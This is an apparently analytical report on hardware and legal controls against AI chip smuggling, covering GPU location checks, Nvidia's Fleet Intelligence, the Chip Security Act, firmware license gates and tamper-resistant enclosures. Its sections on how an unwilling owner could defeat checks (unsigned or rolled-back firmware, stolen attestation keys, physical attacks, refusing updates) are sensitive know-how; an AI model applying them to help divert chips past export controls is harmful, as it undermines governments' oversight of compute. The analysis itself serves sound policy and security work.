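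A gate is therefore one of several ways to penalize a failure to report, but the only one of these that still affects a chip after officials have lost track of it. The case for a gate is strong when the aim is to deny computing power to a final user of diverted chips who is out of reach. It is much weaker when the aim is to find smuggling routes or deter companies with something to lose, because reports backed by inspections could do most of that. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes throttling as a powerful incentive to comply, but recommends waiting until thorough tests have shown that the location check is accurate and secure.

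### Evidence that does not rely on the vendor's firmware

Several research teams in 2026 tried to get evidence from GPUs without trusting the designer's keys or firmware. Monfared and colleagues tested whether timing could reveal undeclared work on a GPU. In their memory test, the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments, it requests a calculation that has to read the data in an unpredictable order. If the owner has moved the data to the host computer to make room for a large model, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. When the team ran a 72-billion-parameter model on the same GPU, some of the data spilled over to the host, and the verifier could detect this from the delay.

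The memory test barely slows other work, but it takes up most of the memory that an honest owner would want to use. The other tests give the GPU puzzles that take longer to solve when another program is using the same circuits. These tests run continuously, so they use more power and slow the owner's work. Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would raise false alarms or miss a violation, and they do not present the results as proof of what a GPU has computed.

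*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) replaces the chip's secret key with a fingerprint of its hardware. A program makes different parts of a GPU try to update a shared counter at the same time. The order in which they succeed varies slightly from chip to chip because of small manufacturing differences. Among 24 H200 GPUs, one run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

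Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which is very long for a location check. If the running time varied by 1 percent, or 29 milliseconds, the distance estimate would be uncertain by about 2,900 km in fiber. Tee and Happel recognize that an owner could hide a longer signal path in this variation, or speed up the program to gain time. They have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay the same as chips age, move or change temperature.

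Alpay and Alpay build a fingerprint from the time that each part of a GPU takes to reach memory. The fingerprint stayed almost constant through six hours of heavy use and distinguished two Blackwell GPUs without error. But the two GPUs were different models, so the test does not show that the method can distinguish two of the same model. Their location results are stronger, though the hosts of the tested machines did not try to interfere.

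These methods could eventually let a regulator check chips without trusting Nvidia, which would matter most to governments that suspect the company or its home country. The owner still has to run a program and return the answer. The methods also can't withhold a function, because that requires code the owner cannot replace, and on current GPUs only the designer can sign such code.

### What each control needs

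| Designer supplies | Control | Protected key on the chip | Trustworthy counter or clock | Owner's host or driver | If the owner refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Location check by delay | Yes | No | Passes messages to landmarks | No proof of location; the chip keeps working |
| Signed firmware | Metering for reports | Yes | Yes | Sends readings from every chip | The total is incomplete; the chip keeps working |
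| Signed firmware | Detailed workload proof | Yes | Only to help show that no work is missing | Runs software that the CPU can measure | No proof; the chip keeps working |
| Signed firmware | Fixed set of linked chips | Yes | No | Not needed for the limit | The limit stays in place |
| Signed firmware | Shut-off by command | No | No | Delivers the command | The chip keeps working |
| Signed firmware and a gate | Adjustable cap on links | Yes | Yes | Delivers renewals | The chip loses its extra links |
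| Signed firmware and a gate | Region lock | Yes | Yes | Passes messages and approvals | The chip slows down or stops |
| Signed firmware and a gate | Quota or expiring license | Yes, if renewal requires attestation | Yes | Delivers licenses | The chip slows down or stops |
| Nothing | Timing tests and hardware fingerprints | No | No | Runs the test | No evidence; the chip keeps working |
| Nothing | Network taps, inspections and return requests | No, though a key makes inspections harder to fool | No | Not needed, but the owner has to give access | Officials can investigate; the chip keeps working |

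## Enforcement by contract, by law or by the chip itself

There are three ways to make a check on AI chips compulsory. A seller can require it by contract and stop supplying customers who skip it. A law can require it, with penalties for anyone who disobeys. Or the chip's firmware can withhold functions until the check succeeds, as in Petrie's licensing design.

Suppose a company in Malaysia rents out 5,000 GPUs, and they all stop responding to location checks. If a contract required the checks, Nvidia could refuse to sell the company any more chips. That would matter little if the company had already resold the GPUs, and the new owner would have no contract with Nvidia. If a law required the checks, US officials could fine or prosecute people within their reach and bar the company from buying more American technology. In both cases the GPUs would keep running. If the chips themselves enforced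 the checks, the GPUs would slow down or stop when their current approval ran out, whoever owned them.

The three methods can overlap. A law could require Nvidia to build a gate, for example, and Nvidia's virtual GPU software already combines a contract with an automatic loss of performance. By early December 2026 Nvidia had announced a contractual check for some customers and Congress was preparing to vote on one required by law, but a chip that failed either check would keep working.

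### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's contractual check uses a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. It lets them show the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) which chips they have and where the chips are.

Nvidia had introduced the software as an option in December 2025. The customer installs a program on its own servers, and the program sends data to a website that Nvidia hosts. The data covers each GPU's power use, temperature, workload level, memory traffic, errors and software settings, as well as the condition of the links between GPUs. Nvidia presented the tool mainly as a way to save energy and find failing parts early.

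An owner who controls the host computer could fake such data. Nvidia's location feature, planned first for Blackwell GPUs, therefore uses attestation to identify the chip and signal delay to locate it.

Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a GPU. Nvidia said in 2025 that the software only reads data and cannot change a GPU's settings or operation. An owner who uninstalls it or blocks its connection still has a fully working chip, so enforcing the requirement depends on how Nvidia responds.

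Nvidia has not published how it would respond to a neocloud that refuses the software or whose chips stop reporting. Presumably it could withhold support or future chips, which would worry an established neocloud much more than a shell company. Nvidia's announcement also gives no start date and does not specify whether the requirement covers GPUs it has already sold.

The requirement also leaves out many buyers, so a smuggler could pose as a university, a telephone company or a server reseller instead of a neocloud. Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, which may catch some of these smugglers.

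According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs when the company announced the requirement. For comparison, the CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024. The covered GPUs are also a poor test of the tool against smuggling, because their owners installed it while it was optional, and someone planning to divert chips had no reason to do so.

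### Foster's plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who had designed chips as a particle physicist, had proposed a technical condition a year and a half earlier. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), he wanted the Commerce Department to write two sets of rules within six months. One would require chips to be trackable, so that officials could confirm they were where their export licenses allowed. The other would keep chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under the export controls.

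The boot rule would have legally required chips to be built so that they could not boot unless licensed. Reuters noted that this would be more complex to implement than location tracking, and Foster spoke of starting discussions with chip companies about how to do it. The published account does not explain how a chip would detect whether it was licensed.

The rule's usefulness against diversion would have depended on that detail. A permitted buyer's chip with a permanent license issued at export would still start after someone moved it to China. The rule would have stopped such a chip only if the license expired or renewal depended on a location check, which is essentially the loop that Petrie and RAND proposed in 2024.

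The bill that followed, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), kept the tracking but left out the boot rule. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House on May 15, 2025, and Foster was one of its original cosponsors.

Part of his second idea survived for a while as a subject for study. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July working draft that prints old and new wording together, includes an instruction to examine "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. That could have covered shutting the chips off remotely or slowing them down. The instruction was gone by the end of August. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a version he prepared for the previous year's defense bill, includes no such study but does have a clause on kill switches, features that let someone disable a device remotely.

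### What the Chip Security Act would require

The most detailed recent version is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he drafted in late June for the 2027 defense bill. It would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds.

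The definition of a chip security mechanism is very broad. It covers software, firmware, hardware and physical security, and the text lists four options:

- regular on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- regular attestations by a US-based company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for;
- location checks that measure signal delay to a trusted landmark server;
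- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not been diverted.

In this list, "attestation" has its ordinary legal meaning. A company makes a formal statement about its chips, and the chips don't have to produce a cryptographic signature. To use this option, a US company would have to keep secure and continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce could therefore carry out the whole Act without cryptographic attestation. Only the location check clearly depends on the designer's firmware or software. Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies.

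The June text covers chips designed or marketed for data centers and exempts ordinary central processors and most network switches. It puts no requirements on chips in the United States. Factories that only manufacture chips are also exempt, so the technical work would fall to designers such as Nvidia and AMD.

The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law. The last column of the table shows when they would fall if the president signed it on December 31, 2026.

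| Time after enactment | Step | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | July 29, 2027 |
| 270 days | Commerce proposes regulations | September 27, 2027 |
| 1 year | Commerce issues the final rule and requires a mechanism for exported chips | December 31, 2027 |
| 2 years | Commerce reports on possible improvements, and repeats this yearly for three years | December 31, 2028 |
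| Up to 4 years | Commerce may require improvements from the first of these studies | December 31, 2030 |

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the version that a House committee approved in March 2026 with the original of May 2025. Originally, the first requirement was due within 180 days, and Commerce had to adopt any improvements it judged appropriate. Under the newer version, it "may" adopt them. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training who wants a stricter law, suspects pressure from the chip industry. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. The Malaysian smuggler did something similar when he installed his chips just long enough to satisfy inspectors.

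The June text is even weaker on reporting. The March wording that Rehman quotes required the final rule to include a duty to notify BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Under the June text, the rule "may include" such a duty, which would apply after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. Without it, the government might never learn of such a failure.

Anyone who broke the rules would face penalties under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, including up to 20 years in prison for willful violations. Commerce could also keep a register of every covered chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. The CAIS Action Fund describes a more private arrangement, in which location data stays with companies unless they find credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The June text would allow that arrangement but does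 not guarantee it.

Commerce could waive the requirements only if it found that they put too great a burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers could not deal with competing foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

The government would not need to spend much. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates a total cost of $12 million through 2031. It assumes BIS would need ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to write the regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate excludes the cost of the mechanisms themselves. The office doesn't treat conditions on an export license as a new government-imposed burden, because companies have no presumed right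 to a license.

### The clause on kill switches

A clause near the end of the June text separates the Act from an attestation gate. Under that clause, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's "capability or functionality". Its two examples are a kill switch and geofencing, which makes a device work differently depending on its location. Under a second provision, the section does not direct Commerce to mandate a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

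The Act's treatment of the main proposals for AI chips is fairly clear. It allows a delay-based location check delivered as a software update, because the check does not affect the chip's performance. A region lock is a form of geofencing. Petrie's expiring license, RAND's fallback to 1 percent of performance and a cap on links between chips would all hinder a chip's functions, so the Act does not direct Commerce to require any of them.

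This wording limits how people may interpret the Act but does not make kill switches illegal, so the CAIS Action Fund overstates it by writing that the Act "explicitly forbids" them. Nvidia could still build a gate voluntarily, and a customer could still agree to one in a contract. Another provision preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export law, and the department already attaches conditions to export licenses. The Act does not settle whether the department could use those powers to demand a gate.

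Commerce would find it hard, though, to use the Act itself for that purpose. The department may later require "enhanced" mechanisms, and its studies must cover methods of preventing unauthorized use, which could arguably include a gate. But a chip company would answer that Congress had named kill switches as something the Act did not call for, and that argument seems stronger. The bill's supporters can also cite the clause in reply to Nvidia, which argues that kill switches would make its chips less secure.

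### The route to the 2027 defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) linked the bill's new urgency to the previous week's indictment in the Super Micro replica-server case.

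Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. In July lawmakers moved to include it along with two other measures on chip exports. Beijing denounced the move, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. In early December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures. Politico considered his endorsement significant, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

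The text of the defense bill came out on December 8, 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, lists the Chip Security Act as part of the bill. The bill also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment.

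The bill was due before the House Rules Committee on December 9 and would then go to both chambers for a final vote, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the export controls within days.

These early reports do not mention the clause on kill switches, so the June wording suggests what is in the December bill but does not prove it. Lawmakers changed other parts during the negotiations. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that they had softened the MATCH Act. Still, the reports describe tracking and do not mention any requirement that chips stop working.

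McGuire also said the legislation would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. A buyer there who wanted to own such chips would have to get them through diversion.

### What the industry says it can build

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since given a different account of Nvidia's own view in a November 12 interview with MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes. He said that Nvidia's representatives had worked with him on the technical questions, and he described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

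Foster, a sponsor of the bill, is recalling private conversations, and he says Nvidia put nothing in writing. The company did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. But Nvidia's public conduct supports his basic point. The CAIS Action Fund quotes an earlier statement by the company that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia was requiring some customers to use a tool that verifies location.

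The trade group's objection may have gone beyond whether the software can exist. Industry associations have asked for tests at global scale before any mandate and pointed out that many data centers have no outside connection. The CAIS Action Fund calls the demand for testing a trap, because companies oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as a reason to wait. Through Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia now has experience with more than 100,000 GPUs, which weakens the case for testing first. For isolated data centers, Commerce could accept audits or company statements instead.

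The effect on competitiveness is harder to judge. The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, warns that tracking could make American chips less attractive to foreign buyers. Supporters reply that tracking could let officials allow larger exports to countries they now regard as risky, and that without it the government must either block sales to whole regions or tolerate smuggling. Under the June text, Commerce would recommend where export controls could be more flexible for chips with security mechanisms, but there is no guarantee that any control would be relaxed. Foreign buyers would therefore get the tracking first and might not get easier access later.

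Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, avoided the question of a mandate in his prepared remarks to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling" and that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and he offered to share information with the government. He took no position on the Chip Security Act and did not mention any function that would stop a smuggled chip from working.

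Nvidia's confidence, as Foster reported it, also concerns only the Act's anti-smuggling measures. Nvidia has not said publicly whether it could implement the boot rule Foster proposed in 2025, how long that would take, or how well it would resist an owner with physical access to the chip.

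## Whether an unwilling owner could avoid the check

In 2024 Petrie argued that a firmware gate could hold well enough against an unwilling owner to be useful. The argument has five premises:

1. The chip will not run altered firmware.
2. The chip will not run older firmware that lacks the check.
3. The owner cannot get the chip's secret key and use it to sign false reports.
4. The owner cannot use the chip in a way that skips the check.
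5. Any attack that still works costs too much to repeat on thousands of chips.

If all five are true, nearly all diverted chips would stop working once their licenses ran out. Petrie claims only that the firmware could "partially solve" the problem. He expects some physical attacks to succeed but relies on them being expensive and hard to repeat. An owner who unlocked three chips would gain little, since training a large model takes thousands.

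### Altered firmware

The defense here is secure boot, which has a good record in ordinary use. For years, the Nouveau developers could not run their own firmware where they needed it. Petrie and Aarne add that Nvidia appears to have formally verified the security code on its GPUs' small controllers, meaning it proved mathematically that the code meets its specification. Such a proof assumes that the specification is right and that the hardware is working normally.

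However, in February 2025 AMD disclosed that its processors did not properly verify the signatures on microcode, so an administrator could load microcode AMD had not approved. AMD issued new microcode and start-up firmware to fix this. *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), a notice from the server maker MiTAC, repeats AMD's statement that it knew of no such attack on any system.

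The flaw shows that an owner may not need to steal a signing key or break the mathematics of signatures, though it was in CPUs and so does not show that Nvidia's check is weak. AMD's fix suits a customer who rents a server, because the customer can use attestation to confirm that the fix is in place. Under a chip control, an owner who wanted to run unapproved microcode would just not install the fix.

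Physical attacks are another weakness. Petrie and Aarne warn that on chips without suitable defenses, these attacks can make secure boot accept firmware it should reject. Designers can defend against this by having the chip repeat important steps and compare the results. Nvidia has published too little about the H100 for outsiders to judge how well it would resist such attacks.

### Older firmware

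Petrie bases his confidence in rollback protection on one passage in Nvidia's product brief for a version of the H100, which lists it as a feature of the security chip that checks the firmware memory on the board. But much of the H100's firmware comes with the driver instead, and a gate might well run in that firmware. It is unclear from the passage whether the same protection covers it. On new chips, the designer could make sure it does before sale, so the assumption of rollback protection is stronger for them than for H100s already in use.

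An owner could also avoid the check by running a faulty release. Suppose version 7 of the firmware contains a mistake that lets owners avoid the license check, and Nvidia corrects it in version 8. A chip whose minimum version is still 7 can run the faulty release for the rest of its life. Petrie recommends testing each release thoroughly and telling owners to install corrections, but an unwilling owner would ignore the instruction. Designers can sign and release the wrong code, as Nvidia did when it accidentally removed its own mining limit.

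### The chip's secret key

An owner who had the chip's secret key could sign a false report that the chip was running approved firmware. A regulator who believed the report would keep issuing licenses. The key would not let the owner write licenses, because those need the regulator's signature. The check in Petrie's firmware uses only a public key, so reading the chip's secrets would not by itself unlock the chip.

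Nvidia protects each GPU's key by keeping it in the chip's fuses. The most relevant evidence against this defense comes from server processors. In 2025 researchers with physical access to servers showed that they could obtain attestation keys from Intel processors, and Intel responded that its protection does not cover such attacks. In an October announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel acknowledged that the problem also affected newer models, including the Xeon 6, and kept the same position. The researchers also reported a physical attack on AMD's protection for confidential data. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) that it planned no fix because it too considers physical attacks out of scope.

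That limit suits a product for cloud customers, but under a chip control the attacker would be the owner, who can take as long as needed. The findings weaken controls that rely on the CPU's report, including detailed proofs of what a chip has worked on, but they do not show that anyone can read the key in a GPU's fuses.

If every GPU has a different key, an owner who steals one can impersonate only that GPU and would have to repeat the work for each chip. The regulator can also stop accepting a stolen key after discovering the theft.

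### Skipping the check

This premise has the least evidence because no one has publicly built the firmware. Petrie identifies three things that could go wrong: the meter might undercount, some uses of the chip might never trigger the comparison with the allowance, or an owner might disable the step that halts the chip. He suggests canceling the rest of the license if the readings from several meters differ. He says only that the defense of the halting step will depend on how the designer builds it.

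Outsiders could do more to test the parts that already exist. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), one of the two reports that first outlined these licenses, recommended a public prize for finding flaws in the security hardware of current AI chips. Petrie wanted researchers with no ties to the manufacturers to attack the finished design before anyone relied on it. Nobody has done this yet, so the premise is still based only on a flowchart.

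### The cost of repeating an attack

An attack has a one-time cost *F*, for working out how to do it, and a cost *c* for each chip. An owner with *n* chips therefore pays

*F* ÷ *n* + *c*

per chip, and the attack is worthwhile if this is less than the value of unlocking one.

If the owner exploits a flaw in the firmware, *c*, the cost of unlocking each additional chip, is close to zero. If finding the flaw cost $20 million, an owner with 100 chips would pay $200,000 for each, but an owner with 10,000 would pay only $2,000. Physical attacks don't get cheaper in the same way. If each chip took a laboratory one day, ten laboratories would need 1,000 days to unlock 10,000 chips, which would by then be nearly three years older. The work would probably destroy some of them.

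Ansari judges that altering or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for very capable attackers. That judgment seems reasonable, but it isn't a measurement. Petrie and Aarne say the cost per device is hard to estimate even for the best protective enclosures on the market.

The premise also does not protect against flaws in signed code, which an owner could exploit on every chip that can run that version of the code. A firmware gate is therefore most likely to fail on a large scale because of a programming mistake, and physical attacks are a smaller danger.

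### Owners who never update

An owner could refuse all updates instead of tampering with the gate. A chip that never received the gate would keep working on its old firmware and driver, and the owner could still write new AI software to run on top of them. Eventually, some new programs might need a newer driver. Refusing updates would also leave security flaws uncorrected, which an isolated data center could tolerate more easily than a cloud company with outside customers.

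Frozen software would probably not determine how long the chip stayed useful. Petrie and Aarne cite a useful life of 2.7 to 3.9 years for chips in the most advanced AI development. That range reflects the growth of total computing power, so it also applies to chips with the latest drivers. After that, the old chips could still run finished models or train smaller ones.

Refusing updates is harder on a chip that already has the gate. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each license state a minimum firmware version, so that a chip running anything older would stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives three months as an example of how often a chip might have to update. A minimum version would force a licensed owner to replace faulty firmware, but it would not affect an owner who had already used the fault to remove the license check. The designer would have to fix a fault and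 get the fix installed before owners learned to exploit the fault.

Forced updates could also let an authority impose ever stricter rules. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that chips could always return to one permanently approved version with a single basic rule, such as a limit on cluster size. But nobody could then correct a flaw in that version without the owner's help.

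A designer could also withhold updates as a penalty, with no gate on the chip, but the penalty would be weak because an owner could get the firmware from someone else. The Nouveau developers suffered because they never had the firmware they needed, whereas the owner of a working H100 already has a complete set. Withholding updates would mostly hurt companies that want support and plan to buy the next generation, and contracts and export laws already apply to those companies.

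### Commercial, criminal and state adversaries

The gate's strength could vary by owner, so the table follows Ansari's three levels of adversary. Criminal groups are the main example of the middle level.

| Adversary | Likely means | How well a firmware gate would probably hold |
|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding rules or fees | Flaws in firmware or license checks; work arranged to look innocent | Fairly well, if the designer enforces secure boot properly and corrects mistakes |
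| Well-funded criminal or other private group | The same, plus physical attacks on selected chips with equipment anyone can buy | Uncertain; better on large numbers of chips than on a few |
| State | The same, plus specialized laboratories and influence over design or manufacture | Poorly on any one chip; on thousands, only if no shared flaw exists |

The need for secrecy limits a company more than its budget does. Petrie and Aarne expect a company under domestic rules to involve only a few trusted employees in an evasion attempt, because any of them might report it, though they note that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in rigging cars to pass emissions tests. A state could put hundreds of specialists on a secret effort, or thousands if it broke an agreement openly.

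Petrie's example of a private group is a secret project with $1 billion and hardware experts that is trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That budget allows up to $100,000 per chip.

Ansari considers tampering by a state during design or manufacture a more serious threat than a state's laboratory work on finished chips, because one hidden weakness could affect an entire production run. The state would need access to the supply chain, which is much harder to get for a country that cannot legally buy the chips.

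When a chip is smuggled, the adversary that matters is the final user. The smuggler may have only a shell company and a warehouse, but the buyer could be a large AI company or have a government's help. A check designed only to defeat smugglers might therefore face an attacker with a much better laboratory.

### Tamper-proof and tamper-evident hardware

A tamper-proof device keeps attackers out or destroys its secrets before they can use them, while a tamper-evident device may let an attack succeed but will show marks that an inspector can find. CNAS warned that commercial security features are not usually built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. It proposed starting with tamper-evident chips and working toward tamper-proof ones in later generations.

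Tamper evidence works by deterrence. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a rule from research on adversaries who want to stay hidden. Cheating does not pay if

*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *C* is the cost of getting caught, and *G* is the expected gain.

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip to make *p* high. If an owner has tampered with a fraction *f* of a large stock and inspectors examine *k* chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the altered chips is about

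*p* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If the owner has altered 1 percent of the chips, inspectors who examine 100 have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip, and those who examine 300 have a 95 percent chance. If the owner has altered half, examining ten gives a 99.9 percent chance. These figures assume that inspectors recognize tampering when they see it and that the owner cannot choose which chips they examine.

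Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for AI chips in general, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but cannot prevent cheating. The analogy suits a treaty whose members admit inspectors. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that relies even less on the chip. The system uses guards, access controls and wiring checks so that seals and hardware keys are never the only protection.

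Neither approach helps with a chip that has disappeared, because nobody can inspect it for marks. An export-control gate is meant to stop those chips, so it needs hardware that can resist an attack or disable itself, which is a higher standard than Ansari recommends.

### Off-switches spread across the chip

Petrie proposed embedded off-switches in 2025 partly because the firmware version has single points that a physical attacker could target. In his design, each small circuit, called a security block, controls a simple but necessary operation, such as addition or the routing of data. An attacker would have to defeat most or all of the blocks without damaging the working parts beside them.

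At just under 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once designers added protection against interference and leaks of secret data. But Petrie's main design stores only public keys, so it has no secret to leak. Even if protection against interference doubled the size of every block, the 10,000 blocks would take up only about 1 percent of the chip.

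The strength of the design comes from repetition. Suppose that an attack defeats any one block 99.9 percent of the time, that the results for different blocks are independent, and that the attacker has to defeat all 10,000. The chance of success on one chip is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 22,000. The calculation breaks down if all the blocks share a design mistake, because one method would then work on every block. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several independently designed kinds, including some that use different cryptography or none. He also wants auditors to take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with the approved design.

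No one has reported testing such a chip. The blocks would also complicate a GPU's layout, and they have to be in the design from an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting AI systems from states, says that chip buyers must raise their security needs before the designer finishes the plans and sends them to the factory.

### A guarantee processor in a protected enclosure

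The other hardware proposal, a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), puts the check in a separate processor and seals it in an enclosure with the AI chip. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this guarantee processor, which could enforce a license, a limit on computation or more complicated rules. If the enclosure detected tampering, it would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

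Enclosures of this kind already protect small cryptographic devices. According to Petrie and Aarne, four devices from IBM and the company Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard, in April 2025. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. Even so, Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, adds that the current version of the standard was not written with state attackers explicitly in mind.

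A GPU is also much harder to enclose. A Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the barrier has to let air or liquid through to cool it. An enclosure also complicates repairs. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected stops to hardware faults. If nobody may open the enclosure, the owner has to install spare chips inside it in advance or replace the whole unit.

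In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build a demonstration unit from ordinary parts for under $5,000. They did not intend the unit to meet all their security requirements, and they were unsure how secure a finished version could be.

Petrie and Aarne's plan for an outside team would cost $10 million to $100 million. They estimate that a tamper-evident enclosure would take one to three years, and that the whole system could be in use in two to four years if it is easy to combine with existing hardware. Planning for an enclosure that could resist attacks by a state would take longer. In January 2024 CNAS estimated that leading companies could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. *AI Security Priorities* gave the same range two and a half years later, which suggests that most of that work has not yet been done, at least in public.

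| | Firmware gate | Embedded off-switches | Guarantee processor and enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main strength | Could reach chips already sold | An attacker must defeat thousands of circuits | One hardened barrier protects everything inside, and the rules can change |
| Main weakness | One flaw could unlock every chip that runs the same version | A shared design mistake could defeat every block; no outer barrier | Breaking one enclosure or processor frees everything inside |
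| Estimated development time | Three months for a first version, six for a sturdier one | Two to four years for a hardware lock, by Petrie's 2024 estimate | Two to four years if it fits existing hardware; longer if built into the chip |
| Need for the chip's designer | Has to write and sign the code | Has to build the blocks into the chip | Smaller if another company supplies the processor; complete if it is on the chip |

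On paper, the off-switches look stronger against physical attacks on large numbers of chips, because an attacker would have to break through more than one barrier. The guarantee processor can enforce more detailed rules, and its designers want to publish the whole design so that rival governments can check it. They also suggest using three processors from different makers, with any two able to outvote the third. Ansari notes that nobody has yet worked out how much passing all its data through another processor would slow the AI chip. The two designs could be combined, since Petrie lists secure enclosures among the extra protections for his blocks.

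Only the guarantee processor offers a way to depend less on Nvidia. Petrie and Aarne prefer to start with the network card that connects a server to the rest of a cluster, because other companies can make one. Amazon already plans to use its own in servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But a network card handles only the data that leaves the server, so it could restrict a training run spread over many servers but couldn't stop the GPUs inside a single server from working together. Controlling those GPUs as well would take an enclosure that forces all their data through the guarantee processor, and fitting one closely around a GPU would be much easier with Nvidia's help.

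## Legitimate users cut off by mistake or by attack

An approved owner, such as a hospital, could lose full use of its chips if a license fails to arrive, whether because of an accident or an attack on the license issuer. The hospital's technicians would have no easy way around the license check, because the chip is built to resist even a smuggler with a laboratory.

### Repaired GPUs that failed attestation

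An Nvidia repair has already caused working GPUs to fail attestation. An H100 reaches its HBM3 memory through several parallel channels, and a faulty channel can be a reason to return the GPU. To avoid some of these returns, Nvidia introduced a repair for certain Hopper GPUs. Before a return, diagnostic software burns fuses to permanently disable the faulty channel, and the GPU then works normally.

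The repair also changes some values that attestation measures. According to an Nvidia advisory, drivers older than 550.127.05 did not recognize the change as legitimate, so a repaired GPU failed with a message about mismatched measurements. The advisory lists five affected driver versions, from 550.54.14 to 550.113. Tampering can produce the same kind of message, so Nvidia suggested that customers refer their security teams to the advisory, which describes such failures as "not a security vulnerability".

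Nvidia has not said how many GPUs this affected. A customer could read the advisory, install the newer driver and keep using the GPU. Under a strict gate, the authority would have refused to renew each repaired GPU's license, and the GPU would have stopped working when its current license expired. The newer driver would have solved this only for GPUs that failed after its release. If a GPU failed earlier, the repair meant to avoid a return would have made it useless.

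Nvidia could have prevented the failures by publishing new reference measurements before making the first repair. But a failed check did not by itself stop anyone's GPU, so Nvidia had less reason to be that careful than a company would if its chips had to pass the check to work fully.

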